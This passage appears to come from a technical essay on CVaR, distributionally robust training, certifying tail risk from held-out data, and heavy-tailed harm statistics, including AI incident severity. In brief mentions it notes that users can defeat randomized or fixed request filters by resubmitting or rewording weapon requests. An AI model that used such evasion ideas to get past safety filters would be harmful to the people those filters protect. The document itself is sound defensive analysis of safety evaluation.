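Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence by using a randomized classifier. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong on 10% of examples, and no two are wrong on the same example. Each has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%. A system that picks one of the five at random for each request has a 20% chance of error on half of the examples and no chance of error on the rest. The CVaR of this expected loss is 0.2, and the average accuracy is still 90%.

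More generally, a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error. CVaR is at most the smaller of 1 and the average error divided by α, and a deterministic classifier's CVaR always equals this limit.

The improvement from randomizing depends on averaging over the random choice before selecting the worst cases. One request in ten still gets a wrong answer, so the worst 10% of actual answers are all wrong. Randomizing spreads the risk more evenly across inputs, which may matter if each input is a person's loan application. But it does not reduce the number of errors, so it would not reduce the number of catastrophes.

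Here a majority vote would do much better than a random pick, because on every example at least four of the five classifiers are right and the vote is never wrong. Gupta and colleagues show that in two-class problems the worst-case error of a vote is at most twice that of a random pick. The vote's worst-case error is zero if the random pick's error probability is below one half on every example. But a vote is a deterministic classifier, so the equivalence applies again, and the vote with the fewest errors among all possible votes also has the lowest CVaR.

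Zhai and colleagues trained a randomized mixture by adapting boosting, a method that trains models one after another and gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. They then chose the probability of using each model with a linear program that minimizes CVaR on a validation set. They tested mixtures of 50 or 100 models on four datasets. At small α, the mixtures had much lower CVaR than ERM but were less accurate on the majority group. At large α, the linear program put almost all the probability on the first model, an ordinary ERM model.

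Zhai and colleagues warn that users can exploit the randomness, for instance by resubmitting a credit card application until the system approves it. The same applies to a request filter. If it has a 20% chance of missing a particular weapon request on each attempt, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Limiting the adversary

Another way to avoid the equivalence is to keep the classifier deterministic and restrict the set of reweightings. Hu and colleagues attribute their negative results to an adversary that can weight each case separately, so it just picks out the errors. They propose sorting the training data into groups, for example by class or place of collection, and letting the adversary reweight only whole groups.

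Suppose one group makes up 90% of cases and another 10%. Model C gets 5% of each group wrong. Model D gets 2% of the large group and 22% of the small one wrong, which is 4% overall. At α = 10%, the CVaR of the zero-one loss is 0.5 for C and 0.4 for D, so D is better, as it is under ERM. If an adversary has the same cap but can only reweight whole groups, it puts all the weight on the small group. The worst-case error rates are then 5% for C and 22% for D, so C is better.

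Hu and colleagues limit the divergence between groups instead of capping the weights. With f(r) = (r − 1)² and a small enough limit δ, their objective equals the overall error rate plus √δ times the standard deviation of the error rate across groups. At δ = 0.5, which they use in their experiments, the objective is 5% for C and 8.2% for D.

Users may not know the relevant groups in advance. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let the adversary change how common each kind of input is, but not the probability of each label given the input. Their objective is the CVaR of the conditional risk, which is the average loss over all the labels an input might have. If every input has a 10% chance of an unpredictable label, even the best classifier's individual losses have a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%, because the adversary can select the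 unlucky cases. The conditional risk is 0.1 for every input, so its CVaR is also 0.1. The two CVaRs are equal when the input fully determines the label. Duchi and colleagues also assume that the conditional risk varies smoothly, so that similar inputs have similar risks.

Neural networks can also define the permitted shifts. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), the adversary is a generative model, which learns to produce data resembling the training set. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replaced the generative model with a second network that computes a weight for each example. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. In their tests, this gave higher accuracy on the worst subgroup than plain CVaR training. They note that the permitted set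 must cover the shifts that matter without being so broad that no model can do well on all of it.

All of these reweighting methods leave out inputs that are absent from the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) instead search for the worst distribution that a diffusion model can produce, which can include new inputs. They limit the model's error in reconstructing the training data to keep this distribution from moving too far from that data.

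### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example. Its training losses are then all zero, and so are their mean, their CVaR and every other reweighted average. Many different models achieve this, and the objective doesn't distinguish between them. The model that training reaches depends on the starting point and the path of the optimization, a tendency researchers call implicit bias.

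*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies every method that assigns weights to the training examples at each step and then reduces the weighted loss, including fixed weights, CVaR and other forms of DRO. For linear models with squared loss, the paper proves that all such methods reach the same model as ERM if they start from the same point and their training error goes to zero. The result also requires the inputs to be linearly independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others.

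Giving a training example more weight doesn't always change the model that training produces. Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples: input (1, 0, 0) with target 1, and input (0, 1, 1) with target 2. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters, so they keep the form (a, b, b). The only parameters of this form that fit both examples are (1, 1, 1). The parameters (1, 2, 0) would also fit both, but training can't reach them. Giving the second example 1,000 times more weight changes the speed of training but not the final parameters.

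Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, where the difference from ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows. They assume that each example's weight settles at a positive value. Plain CVaR may not satisfy that assumption, because it gives zero weight to examples whose loss is below the threshold.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges. For linear models, that direction is the max-margin classifier's, which maximizes the smallest margin (the model's score in favor of the right class) on any training example. At a large margin m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m), so multiplying it by 5,000 has the same effect as reducing m by 8.5. This difference is fixed, so it matters less as the margins grow. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) gives a similar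 result for a class of nonlinear networks, where positive weights affect the course of training but leave the max-margin problem unchanged.

This affects expected cost as much as tail risk. A cost weight of 5,000 on dangerous requests is also a reweighting, so under these conditions training produces the same model as it would with equal weights on all errors.

Regularization can prevent this by penalizing parameters that move far from their starting values, which makes the final model depend on the weights. But Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. For wide networks with the squared loss, if the training error still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order √ε. In their experiment with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed weights and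 a group-based form of DRO all converged to the same parameters under a weak penalty, but not under one 100 times stronger.

Stopping training early also preserves a difference between ERM and re-weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two digit classes with 100 images each and two with only 10 each. ERM separated the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare classes, the network improved on all four classes together by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that ERM takes about √R times as long to learn to distinguish rare classes, where R is the ratio of class sizes. Suitable weights remove most of this delay, but both methods end at the same point. Zhai and colleagues caution that early stopping has helped on some easy tasks but has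 not significantly improved results in real applications.

Weights keep their effect when the model cannot fit all the data. This often happens when practitioners retrain only the last layer of a network on new examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error rate:

weight = r + (r − 1) · κ/(2π − κ),

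where π is the rare class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and κ is the number of trainable parameters per example. The formula assumes a squared loss, normally distributed features and a large dataset. With a rare share of 20% and κ = 0.2, the right weight is 7, while the usual rule of weighting by the ratio of class sizes gives 4. If κ is 2π or more, no weight makes the error rates equal.

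Other remedies change the data or the loss. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes that discarding examples from the common classes works even for networks that fit every training example, though it wastes data. Zhai and colleagues suggest adjusting the loss to give rare groups larger margins, or using a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. Multiplying a power-law loss by 5,000 is equivalent to dividing the margin by a fixed factor. This effect does not fade as margins grow, unlike the fixed subtraction that the same weight produces under an exponential loss, so in a linear classifier the loss weights still affect the final model.

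## What does a low tail risk guarantee?

If a model's CVaR at tail fraction α is at most c, its loss exceeds c in less than a fraction α of cases, whichever objective produced the model. Otherwise, the worst fraction α of cases would all have losses above c, and their average, which is the CVaR, would also be above c.

If losses are never negative, much larger losses must be even rarer. If a fraction q of cases have losses above some x greater than c, those cases add at least qx to the overall mean, and the whole tail adds at most αc. So q is at most αc/x. With α = 1% and c = 10, at most 0.01% of cases can have a loss above 1,000.

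CVaR also limits the mean loss of any group whose share p of cases is at least α. The reweighting formula caps weights at 1/α times normal, so we can give the group's members 1/p times their normal weight and everyone else zero. The mean loss under these weights is the group's mean loss, so it is at most c. This limit holds even for groups that nobody has named. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) point out in *DORO* that a training method requires only the share of the smallest group it should protect.

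Unnamed groups matter because the people a model serves worst often share a combination of traits. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) studied a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied significantly between groups defined by both age and race. Checking age and race separately can miss these differences. The smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older made up about 5% of the data, so they suggest α = 5% to protect groups of that size.

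They also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest group share at which the worst-case mean loss is still acceptable. Suppose a mean loss of up to 5 is acceptable for the list of 100 losses used earlier. The CVaR falls to 5 at α = 13.7%, so every group with at least that share has an acceptable mean loss.

### Groups smaller than the tail fraction

For a group whose share p is smaller than α, the guarantee is weaker, and the group's mean loss is at most cα/p. The group is part of a larger set with share α, and that set contributes at most αc to the overall mean loss. In the worst case, all of that loss falls on the group. With α = 1% and p = 0.01%, the group's mean loss could be as high as 100c.

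Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a filter seeks help with a weapon, and each miss is assigned a cost of 5,000. A filter that misses all of these requests and makes no other errors has an expected cost of 0.5 and a CVaR at 1% of 50. A CVaR limit of 50 would therefore accept a filter that never stops a weapon request.

A limit on expected cost gives guarantees of the same form. If expected cost is at most m and losses are never negative, a group with share p has a mean loss of at most m/p, since the group alone cannot add more than m to the overall mean. The worst fraction α of cases is one such group, so the CVaR is at most m/α. The table gives the highest mean loss that a group can have under three different limits:

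| Group's share of cases | CVaR at 1% at most 10 | Expected cost at most 10 | Expected cost at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

A CVaR limit is much stronger than an equal limit on expected cost. But an expected-cost limit 100 times lower protects every group at least as well as the CVaR limit, and groups smaller than 1% get the same protection from both. The lower limit is harder to meet because small losses outside the tail also count towards it.

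The bound m/α is loosest when such small losses are common. For the two models compared earlier, the bound at α = 1% is 105 for A, whose CVaR was about 101, and 130 for B, whose CVaR was about 51.

As noted earlier, reweighting leaves out inputs that are absent from the training data. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, contrast two changes an adversary could make. Deleting low-loss cases leads to CVaR. Replacing a fraction ε of cases with arbitrary new ones leads to a different worst case:

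(1 − ε) · E[L] + ε · (largest possible loss).

If 1% of future cases are of a new kind, each with a loss of 10,000, the mean loss for the list of 100 rises from 0.77 to about 100.8, far above the list's original CVaR at 5%. If losses have no maximum, the worst case is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore let the adversary add cases only inside a region that holds most of the data, and bound the loss outside it separately.

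A wrong estimate of the distribution causes a similar failure. Löhr and colleagues note that the reweightings behind CVaR form a set around the estimated distribution, and the true distribution may lie outside that set. They instead consider all label probabilities that are plausible given nearby training examples, a range that widens when there are few such examples.

### Cases, responses and episodes

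A CVaR limit applies only to the distribution used to calculate it, and there are usually several to choose from. For a chatbot, one choice is the distribution over users' prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a single prompt and studies the probability of harm over the model's random choice of words. A low probability of harm for one prompt doesn't guarantee a low probability for another. An average over prompts can hide a dangerous one. If one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do, the average harm rate is only 0.01%, but anyone who knows that prompt can get a harmful answer every time.

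Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) combine the two levels in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. They sample several responses to each prompt, discard those that an automatic toxicity score rejects, and define the prompt's loss as the worst human rating among the rest. The tail then consists of the prompts with the highest losses. A limit on this CVaR holds no matter which of the remaining responses the system returns.

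For agents, it can matter even more whether CVaR is measured over single steps or whole tasks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps per task, and each step independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error costing 1,000. Measured over steps, the CVaR at 1% is 1. Measured over tasks, it is about 1,000, because about 1% of tasks contain an error. An operator who sets a limit of 10 would pass this agent using the per-step measure but fail it using the per-task measure.

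### A million queries

The total harm from all uses of a system also has a distribution, and its tail depends on whether failures occur together. Suppose a system answers a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that does 1 unit of harm. In the first version, the failures are independent. In the second, all million queries share a hidden flaw, so they all fail with probability one in a million, and otherwise none fail.

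| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per query | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| CVaR at 1% per query | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63.2% | 0.0001% |
| CVaR at 1% of the total | 4.43 | 100 |
| CVaR at 0.0001% of the total | 9.12 | 1,000,000 |

The first two rows are identical, so neither expected cost nor CVaR computed per query can distinguish the two versions, although the tails of their totals differ enormously. Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the queries' CVaRs, no matter how failures depend on each other. Here that sum is a million times 0.0001, or 100, and the version with joint failures reaches it.

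*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten million queries is 99.995%. If failures instead depend on a single shared flaw, that chance stays at one in a million regardless of the number of queries, but the possible disaster gets larger with use.

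Joint failure also makes estimates unreliable for tasks that require several successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous two-stage task in which one hidden variable determines whether all attempts succeed or all fail. If the variable is favorable with probability 1%, each stage has a 1% success rate when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives 0.01% for the whole task, but the true probability is 1%.

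### Certificates from held-out data

The guarantees so far follow from the true CVaR over all the cases the model may encounter, which nobody can observe. A low CVaR on the training data is weak evidence that the true CVaR is low, because a large network can fit every training example. Evaluators therefore compute a certificate from held-out data, which is not used in training. A 95% certificate is an upper bound on the true CVaR, computed by a procedure that gives a valid bound for at least 95% of the held-out datasets it might receive.

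The simplest case is a set of tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. By this "rule of three", n tests without a failure bound the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure bound it at about 0.1%, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million.

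If each failure costs at most 10,000, those 3,000 clean tests also certify an expected cost of at most 10 and a CVaR at 1% of at most 1,000. Without a maximum cost, they certify neither. The tests must also be independent, because a million tests that share the same hidden condition provide only one observation of that condition.

A clean record cannot show that harm is possible either. Nazeri and colleagues address this by steering a language model towards harmful responses to a prompt. The model assigns each response an exact probability, so the probabilities of the harmful responses they find add up to a lower bound on the harm rate, with no sampling error.

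Certificates for single attempts may not hold for repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones, where an evaluator starts an agent ten times just before each milestone and it fails every time. They calculate how many attempts the agent can make while its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts at single milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success rates in deployment never exceed those in the tests, whatever has happened before, and the tests do not check that assumption.

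### Certifying CVaR itself

When losses take many values, a certificate must bound their sizes as well as their frequency. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) introduced a general method that assumes no particular shape for the loss distribution. The method computes upper bounds for all the quantiles of the loss, which hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, and averages these bounds over the tail. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) used the method to choose instructions for language models, keeping only those with a certified risk below a limit.

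*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an explicit bound for losses between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, it is

held-out CVaR + √( ln(K/δ) / (2nα²) ),

where K is the number of model settings under comparison and 1 − δ is the confidence. For one setting, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 0.12 at α = 10%. At α = 1% it is 1.22, which exceeds the largest possible loss and makes the certificate useless.

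Conformal methods use the held-out data to adjust a setting of the finished model, such as how strict a filter is. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) extended these methods to CVaR. They fix a threshold t using separate data and replace each loss L with t + (1/α) · max(0, L − t), the quantity that Rockafellar and Uryasev average. They then add one imaginary case with the largest possible loss and choose the least strict setting that keeps the average within the limit. With n examples, losses between 0 and 1, t = 0 and α = 1%, the imaginary case alone adds 100/(n + 1) to the average. Certifying a CVaR of at most 0.1 therefore takes at least 999 examples, even if the model makes no errors on them.

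The guarantee from Yeh and colleagues requires bounded losses that move in one direction as the setting changes, and cases whose order carries no information. It covers the draw of the held-out data and the new case together, so it has no separate confidence level, and an unlucky held-out sample can still lead to a setting whose CVaR is too high. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) instead checks a grid of thresholds and certifies a decision rule's CVaR at a stated confidence level.

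*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared several certificates on small samples. The paper's own method sorts the n held-out losses, which divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every way of distributing the future cases among these bins is equally likely. The method sets each future loss to the top of its bin, computes the CVaR for many random arrangements, and takes a high quantile of the results.

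In one test, a model listed the objects in photographs, and the loss was the share of objects it missed. The target was a CVaR at 20% of at most 0.4 with 90% confidence, based on 200 held-out images. These are the results over 1,000 repetitions:

| Certificate | Runs within the limit | Average distance from 0.4 | Labels listed per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 100% | 0.339 | 7.6 |
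| Berk–Jones bound on quantiles | 100% | 0.325 | 6.8 |
| Large-sample approximation | 84.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 95.9% | 0.082 | 3.3 |

The first two methods were far too cautious and made the model list about twice as many labels as necessary. Chen and colleagues proposed the large-sample approximation for language models in 2025. Its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, and with 200 examples the method fell short of the promised 90%.

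These certificates are informative only when α is not too small for the sample size. By the rule of three, up to about 3/n of future cases could have losses larger than any in a held-out sample of n examples. If α is smaller than that, the whole tail could consist of such cases, and a 95% certificate that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape cannot give a bound below the largest possible loss. With 200 examples, this happens for any α below about 1.5%.

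### Changing conditions and missing outcomes

Most of these certificates assume that future cases come from the same source as the held-out data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* by adjusting the system after every outcome. For bounded losses, they prove that the CVaR of the outcomes over T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

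In a test on filtering toxic responses from a small language model, with α = 15% and a target of 0.1, the CVaR stayed close to the target even as the responses grew more toxic, while a fixed filter was much stricter than necessary. The proven bound is far looser and still allows the CVaR to exceed the target by more than 0.15 after 10,000 rounds. The method also adjusts in response to harm that has already happened, so it limits the average of the worst outcomes over a long run but cannot prevent a first catastrophe.

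Deploying a system can change the cases it receives, for instance when users reword their requests to get past a filter. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) accounts for this by recalibrating the system in rounds, and extends its guarantees to CVaR.

Sometimes a system's own decisions hide the outcomes needed to certify its tail risk. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that the CVaR may then remain unknown even with unlimited data. Suppose that outcomes are visible for 25% of otherwise identical cases, and that half of those are 0 and half are 1. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. If every hidden outcome is 0, their CVaRs at α = 50% under the zero-one loss are 0.25 and 1. If every hidden outcome is 1, the two values swap, although the visible records are the same.

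Mansouri's certificates require an assumption about how much hidden outcomes can differ from visible ones. If the odds of a 1 can differ by at most a factor of two, between a third and two thirds of the hidden outcomes are 1. Each model's CVaR then lies between 0.75 and 1, and we still cannot tell from the data which model is better.

Recovering some of the hidden outcomes narrows the range. Mansouri's rule picks the outcomes that are most uncertain and would most change the loss above the threshold, relative to the cost of recovering them. In tests on loan records with known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed threshold. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

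## What happens to the average loss when harms are heavy-tailed?

The average loss in a sample is a poor estimate of expected cost when most of that cost comes from events too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a system's only possible loss is a catastrophe that costs 10,000 and has a probability of 0.0001, so its expected cost is 1. A test on 5,000 examples can turn out as follows:

| Catastrophes in the sample | Chance | Sample mean | CVaR at 1% in the sample |
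|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.3% | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 4 | 400 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 6 or more | 600 or more |

The sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the system's expected cost, but every sample of this size gives a wrong estimate. In 61% of samples the system appears harmless, and in the rest the estimate is at least twice the true expected cost.

CVaR does no better than the mean. With so few nonzero losses, CVaR at 1% is 100 times the mean, so its true value is 100, and it is zero in exactly the samples where the mean is zero.

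Comparisons between models are also unreliable. Suppose we test a second model, with half the first model's probability of catastrophe, on a separate set of 5,000 examples. The second model looks better in only 32% of such comparisons, ties in 53%, and looks worse in 14%.

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single heavy-tailed observation can change which model has the lowest CVaR in the sample, even when the true CVaRs are well separated. This can happen just as easily with ERM, although the paper presents it as a weakness that ERM does not share. In the example above, one catastrophe moves the sample mean from 0 to 2, which can reverse ERM's choice.

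More data reduces the standard error of the sample mean. As a share of the true mean, this error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of catastrophes. An error of 10% therefore takes 100 catastrophes, or a million examples, and an error of 1% takes 100 times as many. The error shrinks at the usual rate for an average because no loss exceeds 10,000.

### Power-law tails

Many harms have no obvious maximum. A common model for them is a power law, in which the chance of a loss above x is

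P(L > x) = (m/x)^k for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest loss and k is the tail index. Doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail. At k = 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Losses from 10 to 100 then add as much to the mean as losses from 100 to 1,000, and so on forever, which makes the mean infinite. For k above 1 the mean is km/(k − 1).

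The worst fraction p of cases accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/k) of the total loss. The table gives that share for two values of p, along with the extra data needed to cut the error of a sample mean tenfold:

| Tail index k | Share of total from the worst 1% | Share from the worst one in a million | Data needed for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 21.5% | 1% | 1,000 times |
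| 1.25 | 39.8% | 6.3% | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | 65.8% | 28.5% | 10¹¹ times |

The last column follows from the size of the largest loss in the sample. Each loss has a 1/n chance of exceeding m · n^(1/k), so the largest of n losses is usually about that size. Its contribution to the sample mean is its size divided by n, which is of order n^(−(1 − 1/k)). When k is above 2, this is smaller than the ordinary random error, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). When k is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the largest loss determines the error. The error then shrinks like n^(−1/3) at k = 1.5 and like n^(−1/11) at k = 1.1. The bounds that Mulumudi and colleagues prove for CVaR have essentially the same exponent.

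Most sample means are too low, and a few are far too high. If harms follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter k = 1.1, the worst millionth of cases supplies 28.5% of the mean, but 37% of samples of a million examples contain none of those cases.

### Which harms have heavy tails?

Researchers have fitted tail indices to many kinds of disaster, using several conventions. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, and *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* report the exponent of the probability density, which is k + 1. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, report 1/k. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, and a survey by Chen and Wang (2024), *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, report k itself. Converted to k, the results are:

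| Harm | Fitted k | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | Clauset |
| Deaths in single attacks and battles | about 1.5 | *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* |
| Deaths in epidemics since 429 BC | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Damage from nuclear accidents after 1980 | 0.55 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
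| Banks' operational losses, by line of business | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that most of the harms have an infinite mean. But Chen and Wang were looking for examples of infinite means, so their list is not a fair sample of all harms. The estimates also rest on few events, because only the largest losses are informative about the tail. Cirillo and Taleb fitted theirs to the deadliest third of 72 epidemics. Their standard error implies a rough 95% interval for k from 0.38 to 1.66, which includes values that give a finite mean.

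In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits them at least as well. In a log-normal, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and the mean is always finite. Corral also doubts that the record is complete, because the Black Death is its only epidemic between 735 and 1485.

The choice between the two curves matters less than it seems, because even a finite mean can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has observed. With Corral's fitted values, the log-normal's mean is about 26 million deaths per epidemic, while the average in the data is 4.9 million. More than half of that 26 million comes from hypothetical epidemics that would kill more people than are alive.

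To rule out death tolls larger than the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale so that the population corresponds to infinity, fit a power law on the stretched scale, and convert the result back. This gives a finite mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the same method to 565 armed conflicts and estimated a true mean at least 1.5 times the sample mean. Corral points out that the stretching changes even the largest recorded death toll by less than 1%, so the data cannot be used to test how the curve behaves near the limit.

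There is a similar dispute over cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found infinite-mean tails in losses from 2008 to 2020, regardless of business sector. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fitted a log-normal and reports that 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. These figures give a k of 0.55 between the first two thresholds and 0.92 between the last two. The apparent k rises with loss size, as it would for a log-normal, whereas a pure power law has a constant k.

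But a log-normal can be nearly as hard to average. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* notes that log-normal averages are unstable in small samples. The mean cyber loss is about 160 times the median, and a log-normal with that ratio has a standard deviation about 160 times its mean. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10% would then take about 2.6 million recorded losses.

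Nuclear accidents show that typical harm can fall while the tail gets worse. Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of their total cost. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, and accidents per reactor also became rarer. Over the same period, the tail changed from an exponential decline to a power law. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety engineering reduces the number of small accidents but sometimes leads to larger ones, though operators may also have begun reporting more small events.

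According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), engineers' safety analyses implied that nuclear losses have a finite mean and variance, but recorded losses have a tail exponent k of 1 or less. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reports that the largest nuclear accidents are outliers even relative to a power law.

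Heavy tails also make a quiet period weak evidence of safety. Clauset counts only five large wars between 1940 and 2003, after ten between 1914 and 1939. In simulations where the risk of war never changes, 62% of histories contain a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The peace would have to last about another century to be statistically significant evidence that the risk had fallen.

### The severity of AI incidents

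Data on AI harms are much more limited. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't give the size of the losses, so they can't be used to estimate a tail index. The ten worst incidents would together cost about a seventh as much as the 1,166 mildest if each step up the scale doubled the cost, but 86 times as much if each step multiplied it by ten.

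Incidents with self-driving vehicles are even less informative. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of them rate as negligible or minor and only three as substantial. *RiskNet* (2026) finds a power-law tail in the number of news reports about each AI incident, but that number measures attention, not harm.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) examined individual errors instead of incidents. It scored the answers of 21 open-weight language models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. For 17 of the models, an exponential curve was not the best fit for how error frequency falls as severity rises. None followed a pure power law, and a tail index cannot be measured on a scale that stops at 4.

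Wang compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both erred on 58.6% of questions. In the upper part of the severity scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. If each point also multiplied the loss by ten, and the scale had no top, those rates would correspond to tail indices of 0.66 and 1.12. DeepSeek's errors would then have an infinite mean loss and Ministral's a finite one, even though the two models have the same error rate.

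Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see signs that the largest AI losses are growing. In 2022 the notable case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Incidents per unit of AI use fell by roughly 80% from 2023 to 2025. This combination of larger losses and less frequent incidents resembles the nuclear record, but Trout and colleagues do not estimate a tail index and say only that losses could become heavy-tailed. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in whether they do.

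### Estimators that resist extreme values

Statisticians have developed alternatives to the sample mean for heavy-tailed data. **Median-of-means** splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. One huge loss changes only one block's average, so it barely moves the median.

The sample mean is the number y that solves Σ(Lᵢ − y) = 0. **Catoni's estimator** replaces each difference in this equation with a function of that difference, which is nearly equal to the difference when it is small but grows only logarithmically when it is large. For a positive scaled difference u, a standard choice is log(1 + u + u²/2). **Truncation**, a simpler method, caps every loss at a fixed level before averaging.

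Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator are less likely than the sample mean to be badly wrong. Suppose we know only that losses have a standard deviation σ, and we want an error bound that holds with 99.9% confidence for n samples. The general bound for the sample mean is about 31.6σ/√n. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) gives bounds that work out to 14.9σ/√n for median-of-means with 56 blocks and 3.7σ/√n for Catoni's estimator. However, Catoni's estimator requires knowing σ, and *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) adds that both methods depend on the chosen confidence level.

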